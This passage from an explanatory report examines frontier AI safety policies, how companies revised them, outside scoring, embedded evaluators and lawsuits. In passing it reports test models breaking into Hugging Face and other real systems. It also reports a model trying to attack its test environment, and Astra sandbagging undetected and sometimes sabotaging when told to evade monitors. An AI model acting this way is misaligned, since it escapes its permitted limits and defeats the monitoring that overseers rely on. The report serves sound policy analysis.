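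- **March 2025:** It dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below.
- **May 2025:** It removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. It explained that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, which a jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft.

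Some changes made the policy stricter, such as the October 2024 addition of a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The May 2025 change looks worst because Anthropic lowered the standard just as it had to meet it, in the same month that it first put ASL-3 safeguards into use. Anthropic's explanation for the change may still be right.

### The three reasons for the rewrite

Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) credited the old policy with some successes. The company had built better classifiers to meet the ASL-3 standard, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version. But Anthropic also gave three reasons the policy could not continue in the same form.

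The thresholds were ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but its results were also ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic added the safeguards as a precaution, but its uncertainty made it harder to persuade others to act.

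Governments had moved slowly. Anthropic had hoped that evidence of dangerous capabilities would lead them to require safeguards from every developer, but it wrote that policy had instead shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth.

**No company could achieve the strictest safeguards alone.** Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a US research organisation, on protecting model weights from theft. RAND called security against top-priority operations by the most capable states "currently not possible" and thought that achieving it would probably require help from the national security community.

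The ambiguity of the thresholds is a good reason to rewrite them but a weaker reason to drop the pause, since a company that cannot tell whether a model is dangerous can still wait. The other two reasons do not show that Anthropic was unable to keep its commitment. The commitment was to pause if it could not build a safeguard, and it could still do that.

Anthropic's argument therefore also depends on the premise that pausing alone would make the world less safe. It argues that if careful developers stopped and others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This could well be true of a pause lasting years, but it is less convincing for a pause of a few weeks, which a company could take without losing its place at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not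 yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

Williams and Freund report another of the company's arguments, about its own incentives. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have required very expensive safeguards or a pause. This gave Anthropic a reason not to declare it, which could have misled the public about the risk. The argument is persuasive, but Anthropic could have dealt with the problem in other ways, such as keeping the commitment and letting an outside body decide when a model had crossed the threshold.

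### What Anthropic promises now

Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, contains statements of very different strength:

| Status | Examples | What would break Anthropic's word |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Keep protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as today's; publish regular Risk Reports; pay for an outside check, about once a year, of whether it followed its main procedures | Letting the protections weaken, or missing a report or check |
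| Public goal | Start "moonshot" research projects on security; keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats | Failing to report progress, but not missing the goal |
| Recommendation to the industry | Make a strong argument, once AI can automate AI research, that no user will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, including users whom a powerful state supports | Not trying to advance the recommendation, but not falling short of it |
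| Contingent on competitors | Delay development if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its closest competitors have strong safeguards that it cannot yet match | Failing to delay when it has the required evidence about competitors |

Anthropic writes "We will" before both goals in the table, as it does on the Roadmap. In a footnote to the policy's overview of safeguards, it also says that the column listing these goals "summarizes commitments", so someone who reads no further could mistake the goals for commitments.

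The commitments that depend on competitors cover two fairly comfortable situations. If Anthropic is about to develop a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors at that level can make such an argument, it must delay until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic also commits to make a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost, though this doesn't necessarily require a delay.

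None of this requires Anthropic to delay when it is level with a careless competitor, the situation that worries people most. There, it says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. Anthropic also has to find out how good its competitors' models and safeguards are, and it admits it will often lack the information. A competitor's secrecy could therefore release Anthropic from a commitment to delay.

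Conditional promises can leave everyone waiting. Suppose two developers each promise to adopt an expensive safeguard once the other has adopted it. If neither adopts it, neither has broken its promise. Many treaties avoid this problem by taking effect for all members once enough countries have ratified them. Developers could do the same by signing a joint commitment that starts on a fixed date once every major company has signed.

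### Was the old commitment binding?

Critics of the rewrite can argue that a promise somebody drops when it becomes hard to keep was never binding. People ask for promises because they expect the speaker's incentives to change. If a friend promises to help you move house and then cancels because he has had a better offer, his honesty about the reason does not help you much. Anthropic also released itself from its promise, which normally only the person who received the promise can do.

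A defender can reply that the policy was never a fixed promise. Anthropic had always called it a living document, and announced the change before reaching the safety levels that might have required a pause. The commitment also led to the stronger classifiers while it lasted.

Both sides are partly right, because Anthropic had made a weaker commitment than many people thought. A company that reserves the right to rewrite its rules promises, in effect, to follow them or to replace them in public. It has some reason to keep them, because people will trust it less if it replaces them. But it will rewrite them once keeping them would hurt it more than losing that trust. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic "gave the impression that its pause commitment was binding" and did not correct people who took it that way.

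A notice period would make such a promise stronger. Anthropic's board can approve policy changes proposed by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and appoint some of its directors. But Anthropic doesn't have to publish a new version until the day it takes effect. If it had to announce any weaker rule six months in advance, the old rule would still apply to a model that was nearly ready. Stricter rules could take effect immediately.

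Another objection is that Anthropic now judges its own arguments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about development or release. If their case relies heavily on competitors' models being dangerous too, the board and the Trust must also approve the Risk Report. Anthropic also judged itself under the old policy, but outsiders could compare its conduct with a list of required controls. They cannot do this with "a strong argument", and Anthropic itself notes that companies may differ widely on what counts as good risk assessment.

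Outside review only partly solves this. Under the policy, Anthropic must obtain a full review only if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and is heavily redacted, or if the Trust asks for one. Since April 2026, the Trust has had to approve the choice of reviewers. The reviewers can publish their disagreement, but they cannot stop a release.

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first, mainly because dropping the pause made it more likely that Anthropic would release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a striking signal that might have moved governments to act, whereas they doubt that a report admitting to high risk would have the same effect. They became more positive after studying the policy closely. They had never thought that Anthropic was likely to pause, and they saw three options:

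1. Keep the commitment and pause if necessary, which in the company's view would mean falling behind and losing its ability to do safety research.
2. Keep the commitment and use the exception, which would tempt the company to argue that its own model added little risk.
3. Drop the commitment, explain why, and offer more transparency.

They preferred the third option because they considered honesty about constraints better than a commitment the company would not follow. That is a good argument if Anthropic would not have paused, but the comparison leaves out more limited promises. Anthropic could, for example, have committed to a pause of up to three months whenever it lacked a required safeguard. This would have been much easier to keep than an open-ended pause and would have given governments and competitors time to respond.

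Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, or require its board to approve the release of models above a certain capability. They worry that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies without becoming more transparent. They also argue that if the problem is that no company can act alone, then by its own logic Anthropic must push harder for regulation.

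### When OpenAI and Google DeepMind allow a release

The other two companies have kept more explicit conditions, according to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The table leaves out conditions specific to particular kinds of risk, except where it names those risks.

| | To release a dangerous model | To continue developing it | If competitors are less careful |
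|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Keep the current protections and publish an analysis of the risks if the model is significantly more capable than earlier ones | No general requirement to stop | No commitment to delay |
| OpenAI | Judge that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | At the "Critical" level, meet the same standard during development, and halt until the company has specified what safeguards that level needs | May require weaker safeguards, but must say so, stay more protective than the competitor, and not meaningfully increase the overall risk |
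| Google DeepMind | Judge that the remaining risk is acceptable and that the model weights are secure enough | Secure the weights; for misuse risks, other safeguards can wait until release | May count similar models with few safeguards as a reason why its own release adds little risk |

OpenAI's conditions are the strictest on paper, because they set a level at which development must stop and limit how far OpenAI may follow a careless competitor. Google DeepMind can treat its security as adequate if it matches what others do for similar models, so one company's low standard could justify another's. Google DeepMind also writes that some safeguards benefit society much less unless the whole industry adopts them, which is close to Anthropic's reason for its rewrite.

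In all three companies, however, insiders decide whether the risk is low enough. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group made up of company leaders makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. A 2025 blog post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI generally does not say how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

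### The release of Astra

OpenAI had to apply these conditions in August 2026. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world systems and write working attacks on them without human help. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had this ability. It had reached that conclusion the night before. The announcement confirms Axios' same-day report, *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). No release date was public, so nobody outside OpenAI could measure the delay.

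OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements, and continued the rest. On August 18, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) disclosed a larger slowdown. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. It restarted that run on August 28. On September 1, *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) concluded that Astra did reach the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI released the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

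The framework alone does not explain the two-week pause, which followed an incident in which another unreleased OpenAI model, during a test of its hacking ability, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during testing. But according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said in mid-August that its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its Risk Report. So OpenAI, which still had a rule about halting development, paused part of its work, while Anthropic, which had dropped its pause commitment, did not. This is only one comparison, and the incidents and models may have differed in ways that outsiders cannot see.

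It is hard to tell whether OpenAI kept its commitment to halt, which applies until the company has specified safeguards for the Critical level. OpenAI announced stricter controls on August 7 but did not say whether they were those safeguards or only a first step towards them. If they were, it could continue any work that complied with them, but if not, it should arguably have halted all development of Astra once it knew that the model was at the Critical level. The phrase "cannot rule out" complicates this further, because the commitment does not say what the company must do while it is unsure whether a model is at that level.

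OpenAI had also written in 2025 that "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level". But on August 18, when Astra already existed, it was still planning the update. Since OpenAI had written "we expect", this was a failed forecast, not a broken commitment. Still, the update would have settled in advance what safeguards a Critical model needed. Without it, OpenAI chose them in the weeks before a major release.

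The evidence it published for the safeguards was mixed:

- **Misuse:** Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of jailbreak tests for cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and account monitoring were supposed to catch what the model did not refuse. OpenAI also limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first.
- **Unauthorised actions:** In tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding computer system instead of solving a very hard task, Sol tried to do so 56 percent of the time and Astra never did.
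- **Monitoring:** In OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company acknowledged that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage.

The monitoring result matters because OpenAI relied on monitors as a second layer of defence in case the model misbehaved. The company argued that Astra was less likely than Sol to misbehave. That may be a good trade, but more of the safety case then depends on the model's good behaviour in tests.

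The framework still seems to have influenced what OpenAI did. The company defined a level of danger in 2023, long before any model came near it. When one did, OpenAI told the public within a day and delayed profitable work. It reported "great cost and delays" to its research from the new security requirements, and estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. The commitment made OpenAI pause and investigate, but OpenAI alone decided when the investigation was sufficient.

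### When a revision is honest

Companies will have to keep revising their commitments, because they write them before they know what their models can do. A company that never changed its policy would eventually be testing for the wrong dangers. Four questions help to distinguish the correction of a mistake from the abandonment of a promise:

1. Has the company learned something that it could not reasonably have known when it made the commitment?
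2. Did it make the change before the commitment became expensive, and does the old rule still cover work that is nearly finished?
3. Does the new rule protect the same people about as well?
4. Did the company say plainly what it was giving up?

A revision can fail one of these questions and still be reasonable. But if it fails the question about protection, the company has abandoned at least part of its promise, however good its reasons, and the other answers show how honestly it did so.

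Anthropic's new thresholds pass fairly well. Anthropic learned from experience that its tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and it has explained each change since. Its decision in May 2025 to drop insiders from the attackers covered by the ASL-3 standard does much worse. Anthropic could probably have worked out earlier which attackers mattered most, and it made the change in the same month that the standard first applied.

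Anthropic abandoned its pause commitment. It already knew about competition in 2023, when it wrote an exception for a reckless competitor. To its credit, it dropped the commitment before it reached the higher safety levels, but a company that always revises a rule before it has to obey it is never bound by the rule. Risk Reports give the public more information than before, but they do not stop a release. Anthropic also could have been plainer about the change. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, called the move away from implied commitments to pause the biggest change in the new version, but he did so in a separate post, and the company's announcement does not use the word "pause".

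OpenAI's revision will be a similar test. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and that the company was working on a framework for this. That would be stricter than its current rules. But its 2025 framework requires it to halt development if a model can fully automate AI research before the company has specified the necessary safeguards. Readers of the new version should check whether it keeps that rule and, if not, how close OpenAI's models were to the threshold when the company removed it.

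## Checking whether commitments are kept

Anyone can compare two versions of a company's policy and see which promises it has dropped. It is harder to tell whether the company has kept the others, and harder still to tell whether its products have become safer.

A goal that outsiders can check might read (with invented numbers): "In March 2026, an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per scenario took control of our agent in 12 of 400 scenarios. By March 31, 2027, we aim to reduce this to 6. The security firm that ran the first test will run the second in the same way and publish the result. We will list any change to this goal here, with the date and our reasons."

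| Part of the goal | In this example | What the company could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12 of 400 scenarios | Present 6 as an improvement when the figure used to be 4 |
| Measure | Scenarios in which an attacker with 100 attempts takes control | Count the attacks it blocked, a number that can rise just because more people attack |
| Date | March 31, 2027 | Say for years that it is still working on the problem |
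| Fixed test | The same method both times | Switch to a weaker attacker |
| Independent judge | The security firm | Decide for itself which borderline cases count |
| Record of changes | The dated list | Replace the 6 with a 10 in February without telling anyone |

Even a goal with all six parts needs enough trials. If the agent had not improved and the two tests produced 18 successful attacks in total, 12 or more of them would fall in the first test by chance about one time in eight. With 4,000 scenarios, a fall from 120 successful attacks to 60 would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

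### Anthropic's Roadmap, goal by goal

Anthropic sets dated goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap and logs its changes to them. Its *Previous goals* contains the old wording of goals that the company has completed or significantly changed. The table tracks the goals from February 19 to October 19, 2026.

| Goal | Original date | Result | Changes | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start one to three "moonshot" security projects | April 1, 2026 | Started two | Set a goal for each project | Anthropic |
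| Work out what extreme security would require and cost | May 15, 2026 | "Broadly achieved", with little work on physical security | Moved to September 30 | Anthropic |
| Build a prototype that ties a model's outputs to its weights | September 30, 2026 | Built | Renamed, to allow for more methods | Anthropic |
| Write a report on data retention | April 1, 2026 | Finished March 29 | No successor goal | Anthropic; the report is internal |
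| Publish policy proposals | July 1, 2026 | Declared complete on July 8 | Two new policy goals in October | Anthropic, though anyone can read the proposals |
| Uphold Claude's Constitution | October 1, 2026 | Partly done; retired October 19 | Later deadline for publishing updates | Anthropic |
| Find jailbreaks better than outsiders do | January 1, 2027 | Achieved October 6 | None | Anthropic |
| Investigate attacks automatically | January 1, 2027 | Open | None | None yet |
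| Keep and search central records of AI development | January 1, 2027 | Open | None | None yet |
| Improve security across the company | July 1, 2027 | Open | Added data centres and computing platforms | None yet |
| Propose how governments can support embedded evaluators | December 15, 2026 | Open | New in October | None yet |
| Propose ways to target the pace of AI development | January 15, 2027 | Open | New in October | None yet |

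The public log even includes the correction of a mistyped date. It shows that ten days before the May 15 deadline, Anthropic moved it because the company thought using the same resources to improve its general security would increase safety more. That may be right, but the general security goal runs until July 2027, so outsiders cannot yet check whether the change improved safety.

The data retention goal was easy to meet. Some customers have an agreement that Anthropic will not keep their data, which makes misuse harder to detect. Anthropic said it would write an internal report on the problem and, within six weeks of that, either publish a new goal or announce that there would be none. On May 5 it announced that there would be none. It explained that it was already running a major project on data retention for certain future models, and that a public deadline would not help the work. This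 is a reasonable way to manage staff, but it leaves outsiders without a date for checking progress. The goal for January 15, 2027 is similar, since Anthropic can meet it by explaining why it decided not to publish a proposal.

The goal on Claude's Constitution had the weakest result. Anthropic kept the public text up to date and used it when assessing its models. But it tested its own arguments about the models' behaviour less extensively than intended, and it stopped routinely checking its training data against the Constitution. In July it had also moved the start of the 90-day period for publishing an update from the internal update to the deployment of a model trained on the updated text. Anthropic retired the goal 18 days after the target date and said it needed to think about which goals work best for alignment. It still plans to keep the public text current, but the Roadmap now has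 no dated goal specifically for alignment.

### Finished work and lower risk

Anthropic's best evidence is for the red-teaming goal. It compared its automated system with the submissions outsiders made to its reward program between April 20 and September 11. The system and the outsiders both tried to get the same 8 questions past 3 generations of the classifiers that guard against biological weapons. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier and tied it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the outsiders had weeks to months.

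The 24 comparisons come from only 8 questions, so they are weaker evidence than 24 independent tests. Anthropic also compared its system with the best single submission each time, although the goal was to match the participants' collective abilities. A crowd might find ten different ways past a classifier while the system finds only one, even if it is a very good one. Anthropic judged that the system's findings were more substantial overall, which was the test it had set in February, and it plans to publish more detail.

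Reaching this goal gave Anthropic a better way to find weaknesses, but the risk falls only when Anthropic fixes them. If an automated system can find stronger attacks in two days than the outsiders found in months, a well-funded attacker may be able to build one too. Anthropic could show that the risk had fallen by reporting how many of the system's attacks still work on its newest classifiers and how often new attacks it generates succeed.

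Other results on the Roadmap are also hard to interpret. Anthropic stopped the routine checks of its training data because they found nothing its existing reviews had missed. The data may have been fine, or the checks may have been poor at finding problems. Anthropic could easily find out by planting 50 bad examples in the data and counting how many the checks catch. Finding nothing in the real data would be reassuring if the checks caught 48 of the planted examples, but would mean very little if they caught 5.

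While developing its prototype for verifying outputs, Anthropic began attaching digital signatures to all its internal token traffic, which revealed one extremely rare, harmless fault. This small, accidental test showed that the system can detect at least some real discrepancies, but an attacker would try to avoid causing one.

### Scoring companies from outside

The White House obtained its eight commitments from AI companies in 2023 and 2024 without setting up any way to monitor them. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for evidence in what 16 companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024. A company earned a point for each of the 30 indicators on which it had published enough evidence. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, and the whole team settled the rest.

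The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, and Apple, which had signed less than six months before the cutoff, came last with 13 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another, but the companies' individual scores fit the lower figure.

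A low score does not show that a company broke a commitment, because it may have done the work without publishing anything. Publishing details of how model weights are protected could even help thieves. High scores can also mislead. Companies averaged 92 percent on marking AI-generated images and audio, but half of them made no models that generate either and got full marks, worth 4 of their 30 points, because the commitment did not apply.

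In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) studied what companies promise rather than what they do. For SaferAI, a nonprofit that researches AI risk management, they scored 12 companies' safety policies on 65 weighted criteria. They took the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so they expected a young industry to score low. The median score was 18 percent. Anthropic's May 2025 policy scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere's scored lowest, at 8 percent. Most companies could improve a lot by copying their competitors, since a policy that combined the best passage on each criterion would have scored 54 percent.

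Two companies changed their policies during the study, and both weakened some commitments without clearly explaining why:

- xAI, the developer of Grok, had committed in February 2025 to let outsiders test its safeguards. In August it wrote only that it "may" give outside testers unredacted documents. It also removed the specific capability thresholds in its draft. Its model Grok 4, released in July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.
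- Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI that substantially accelerates AI research, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. It replaced this with "substantially accelerating from historical rates", without a number. It had also written that it "will" update safety cases after release, and changed this to "may".

An outsider could have argued that a model that made research 2.5 times as fast had crossed Google DeepMind's old threshold. Under the new wording, the company can answer that this is not "substantial". Stelling and colleagues note that a company can weaken its public text while keeping or even improving its internal practice. But unless the company publishes its reason for the change, outsiders can't tell whether it has learned something or lowered its standards. SaferAI had also helped to write the policy of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates that came third. The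 researchers disclose this and publish their reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can check for favouritism.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers policies and conduct. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, including survey answers from five of them. Seven experts then graded the companies in six areas. Each expert chose how to weight the 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

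| | White House commitments | Safety policies | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C (2.28) |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ (1.32) |
| Lowest of all companies | Apple, 13% | Cohere, 8% | Mistral, F (0.33) |

OpenAI's scores of 83 and 33 percent are consistent. It published evidence that it had met most of the terms of a vague agreement, but its written policy fell far short of what a nuclear operator would write. Rankings also depend on what a study counts. Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind for its written policy but was well behind it in the index, which covers more of the companies' conduct.

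The index grades are expert judgements, and small differences between them mean little. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is a C+ in the index's text but a C in its table. A C would be a fall from the previous edition's C+, though the score is only 0.02 points from a C+. Since that edition, the institute had also added a panel member and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, so part of any change in a company's grade could come from changes to the index rather than the company. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, so a company could lose credit for disagreeing about policy. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report.

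Expert judgement is still useful for questions that a checklist handles badly. A checklist can record that a company has a whistleblowing policy, but the panel also considered whether the company had retaliated against people who spoke up. In several cases, it found that a company's record did not match its policy.

### How a better score can mislead

A safety test can become too easy, as Anthropic's most concrete tests of automated research did. An agent that fails once in 100 attacks has a 37 percent chance of getting through a test of 100 attacks without failing. One that fails once in 10,000 has a 99 percent chance. If both pass, they get the same score, although one is a hundred times safer. The company then needs a larger test or a stronger attacker. It should run the old and new tests together at least once so that people can compare the new results with the old ones.

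Companies that set their own goals can choose easy ones, and a company that reaches every goal is probably not setting hard ones. Anthropic states how confident it is of reaching its goals, which helps readers spot the easy ones. It was "highly confident" that it would finish the data retention report and start the security projects, and it did both. It had only "moderate confidence" in the red-teaming goal but reached it early, which is more impressive. On the Constitution goal, it was least confident about the parts that used interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. It reported good progress on those parts but fell short on testing its own arguments. Over several years, readers could compare these forecasts with the results.

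A failure rate can also fall while the number of failures rises. Suppose that an AI agent has a serious failure in 2 of every 100,000 sessions. A year later the company has halved the rate, but customers use the agent four times as much:

First year: 10 million sessions × 2/100,000 = 200 failures

Second year: 40 million sessions × 1/100,000 = 400 failures

The company can truthfully report that it halved the failure rate, even though its expected failures doubled. To keep the total at 200, it would have had to cut the rate to a quarter of its original level. The rate is more useful to a customer deciding whether to run one more session, but a regulator who has to consider everyone the agent harms needs the total. The company could reply that the benefits also quadrupled, which is a fair point if the people who benefit are the ones who bear the risk.

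Even one catastrophic failure is too many. If each session had a 1 in 1 billion chance of causing a catastrophe, 100 million sessions would carry a risk of about 10 percent. Halving the chance per session and quadrupling use would raise the risk to about 18 percent. A company that publishes a failure rate should therefore also publish how much people use the product, and say when it gives the product new powers, such as access to bank accounts, that could make failures worse.

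### Procedural reviews and embedded evaluators

Outsiders can check more if a company lets them see unpublished material. Anthropic's yearly outside review of its procedures is a limited check of this kind. Stelling and colleagues quote the 2025 version of the policy, under which the review covered "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer can confirm that Anthropic published a Risk Report on time and that the right people approved it, but the report could still pass with weak evidence, such as the evidence on automated research that METR found inadequate in May. A procedural review is still useful because a company that skips its own procedures has probably not assessed the risk properly.

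In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to a much closer check by *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. They are supposed to verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess its models during and after training. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. METR was the first organisation to receive this access, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with its equipment and internal tools, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports.

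*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. METR may therefore be able to state a conclusion without being able to explain the reasons for it, as in much of its November assessment. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material. Without that right, readers could not have distinguished a conclusion supported by secret evidence from one supported by hardly any evidence.

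In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and is not independent. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it were subject to the rules for accountants.

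The objection about authority is the strongest. A bank cannot remove its supervisors for findings it dislikes, and regulators can punish a bank that ignores them. METR can only publish, and it has a reason to be careful about what it publishes if it wants to keep its access. METR had earlier written, in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it did not intend to claim to have audited anything or provided "meaningful oversight". Publication still puts some pressure on Anthropic, which would find it embarrassing to expel METR after a critical report, and METR has already published several criticisms of the company's evidence. Six people with inside access can also learn things that outsiders could not, however many of them there were.

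Other evaluators may have different conflicts. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. It also works with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, which could pay for far more staff than METR has. However, Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in those clients trusting the technology.

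Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Its policy proposal for December 15, 2026 is supposed to cover funding, access and the protection of independence. Governments could answer much of Gyges's objection by giving evaluators a legal right to stay and paying them from a fund that all developers pay into.

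Even under the present arrangement, METR's staff could look into questions about the Roadmap that nobody can answer from published documents. They could ask to read the report on the red-teaming results, find out whether Anthropic has fixed the jailbreaks, and plant bad examples in the training data to see whether anyone notices.

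## Legal consequences of promises and warnings

An evaluator can publish a finding that a company broke a commitment, but only a regulator or a court can impose legal consequences. US law treats false assurances, broken commitments and honest warnings differently, and the same statement can protect a company from lawsuits by one group while helping another group sue it.

### Deception law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive their customers. Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1983, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people who are acting reasonably and is *material*, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. Leaving out an important fact can also be deceptive. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

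The FTC also expects companies to have evidence for a factual claim before they make it. A company that advertises "our agent resists 99 percent of attacks" without testing it breaks the rules, even if the figure later turns out to be right.

In 2020, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the video-call company Zoom of falsely telling users that their meetings had end-to-end encryption, which lets only the participants unlock them. According to the FTC, Zoom held keys that could have given it access. Zoom settled without paying a fine and agreed to have outsiders assess its security every other year.

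In 2024, the FTC accused Evolv, which makes AI-powered security scanners, of overstating how well they detect weapons. One of its scanners had missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student at a school. Evolv settled and had to let some schools cancel their contracts. Any scanner will miss some knives, but the FTC objected that Evolv had claimed more than its evidence supported. If Evolv had truthfully told schools that its scanner found 80 of 100 large knives in tests, it would have been in a much better legal position after the same stabbing.

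Both companies' claims were specific enough to check. A company that says "our chatbot is safe" can argue that this is *puffery*, vague praise that no reasonable customer takes as fact. That defence weakens if the company also describes how carefully it tests each model. It also can't rely on a fine-print disclaimer, because the FTC does not accept fine print that contradicts the main message.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

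States have similar consumer protection laws. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI under these laws in their own state's courts. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), an Associated Press story, they also allege that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing.

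To win on the testing claim, a state would have to show what OpenAI told the public about its tests and why this was misleading. Proof that ChatGPT gave someone terrible advice would not be enough, because a well-tested product can still fail. That proof would matter more for the states' other claims, such as Iowa's allegation that OpenAI did not give proper warnings.

OpenAI replied that it had built protections for teenagers that many other AI products lack. It added that "no system can be perfect", as quoted in Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). That is true, but it does not answer an allegation about what the company said. OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and the Associated Press notes that all the incidents in the suits may have happened earlier. The states doubt that the current version is less dangerous.

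The eight U.S. states suing OpenAI want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can demonstrate that these are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). If a court took "demonstrate" to mean "prove", it would be requiring a guarantee that no developer can give.

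These are all allegations, and the cases are at an early stage. Florida had already sued in June, and in September it asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in mid-November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Courts may never decide whether OpenAI's statements were false, because companies often settle. In August, Meta ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media by agreeing to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures.

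California sued OpenAI in November over a more specific assurance. The Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns the July attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents took part over about two and a half days. The state alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it tested such models under strict control and with constant oversight. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. An assurance of constant oversight is easier for a court to judge than a claim that a chatbot is safe, because the court can compare it with the company's monitoring records.

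### Broken commitments

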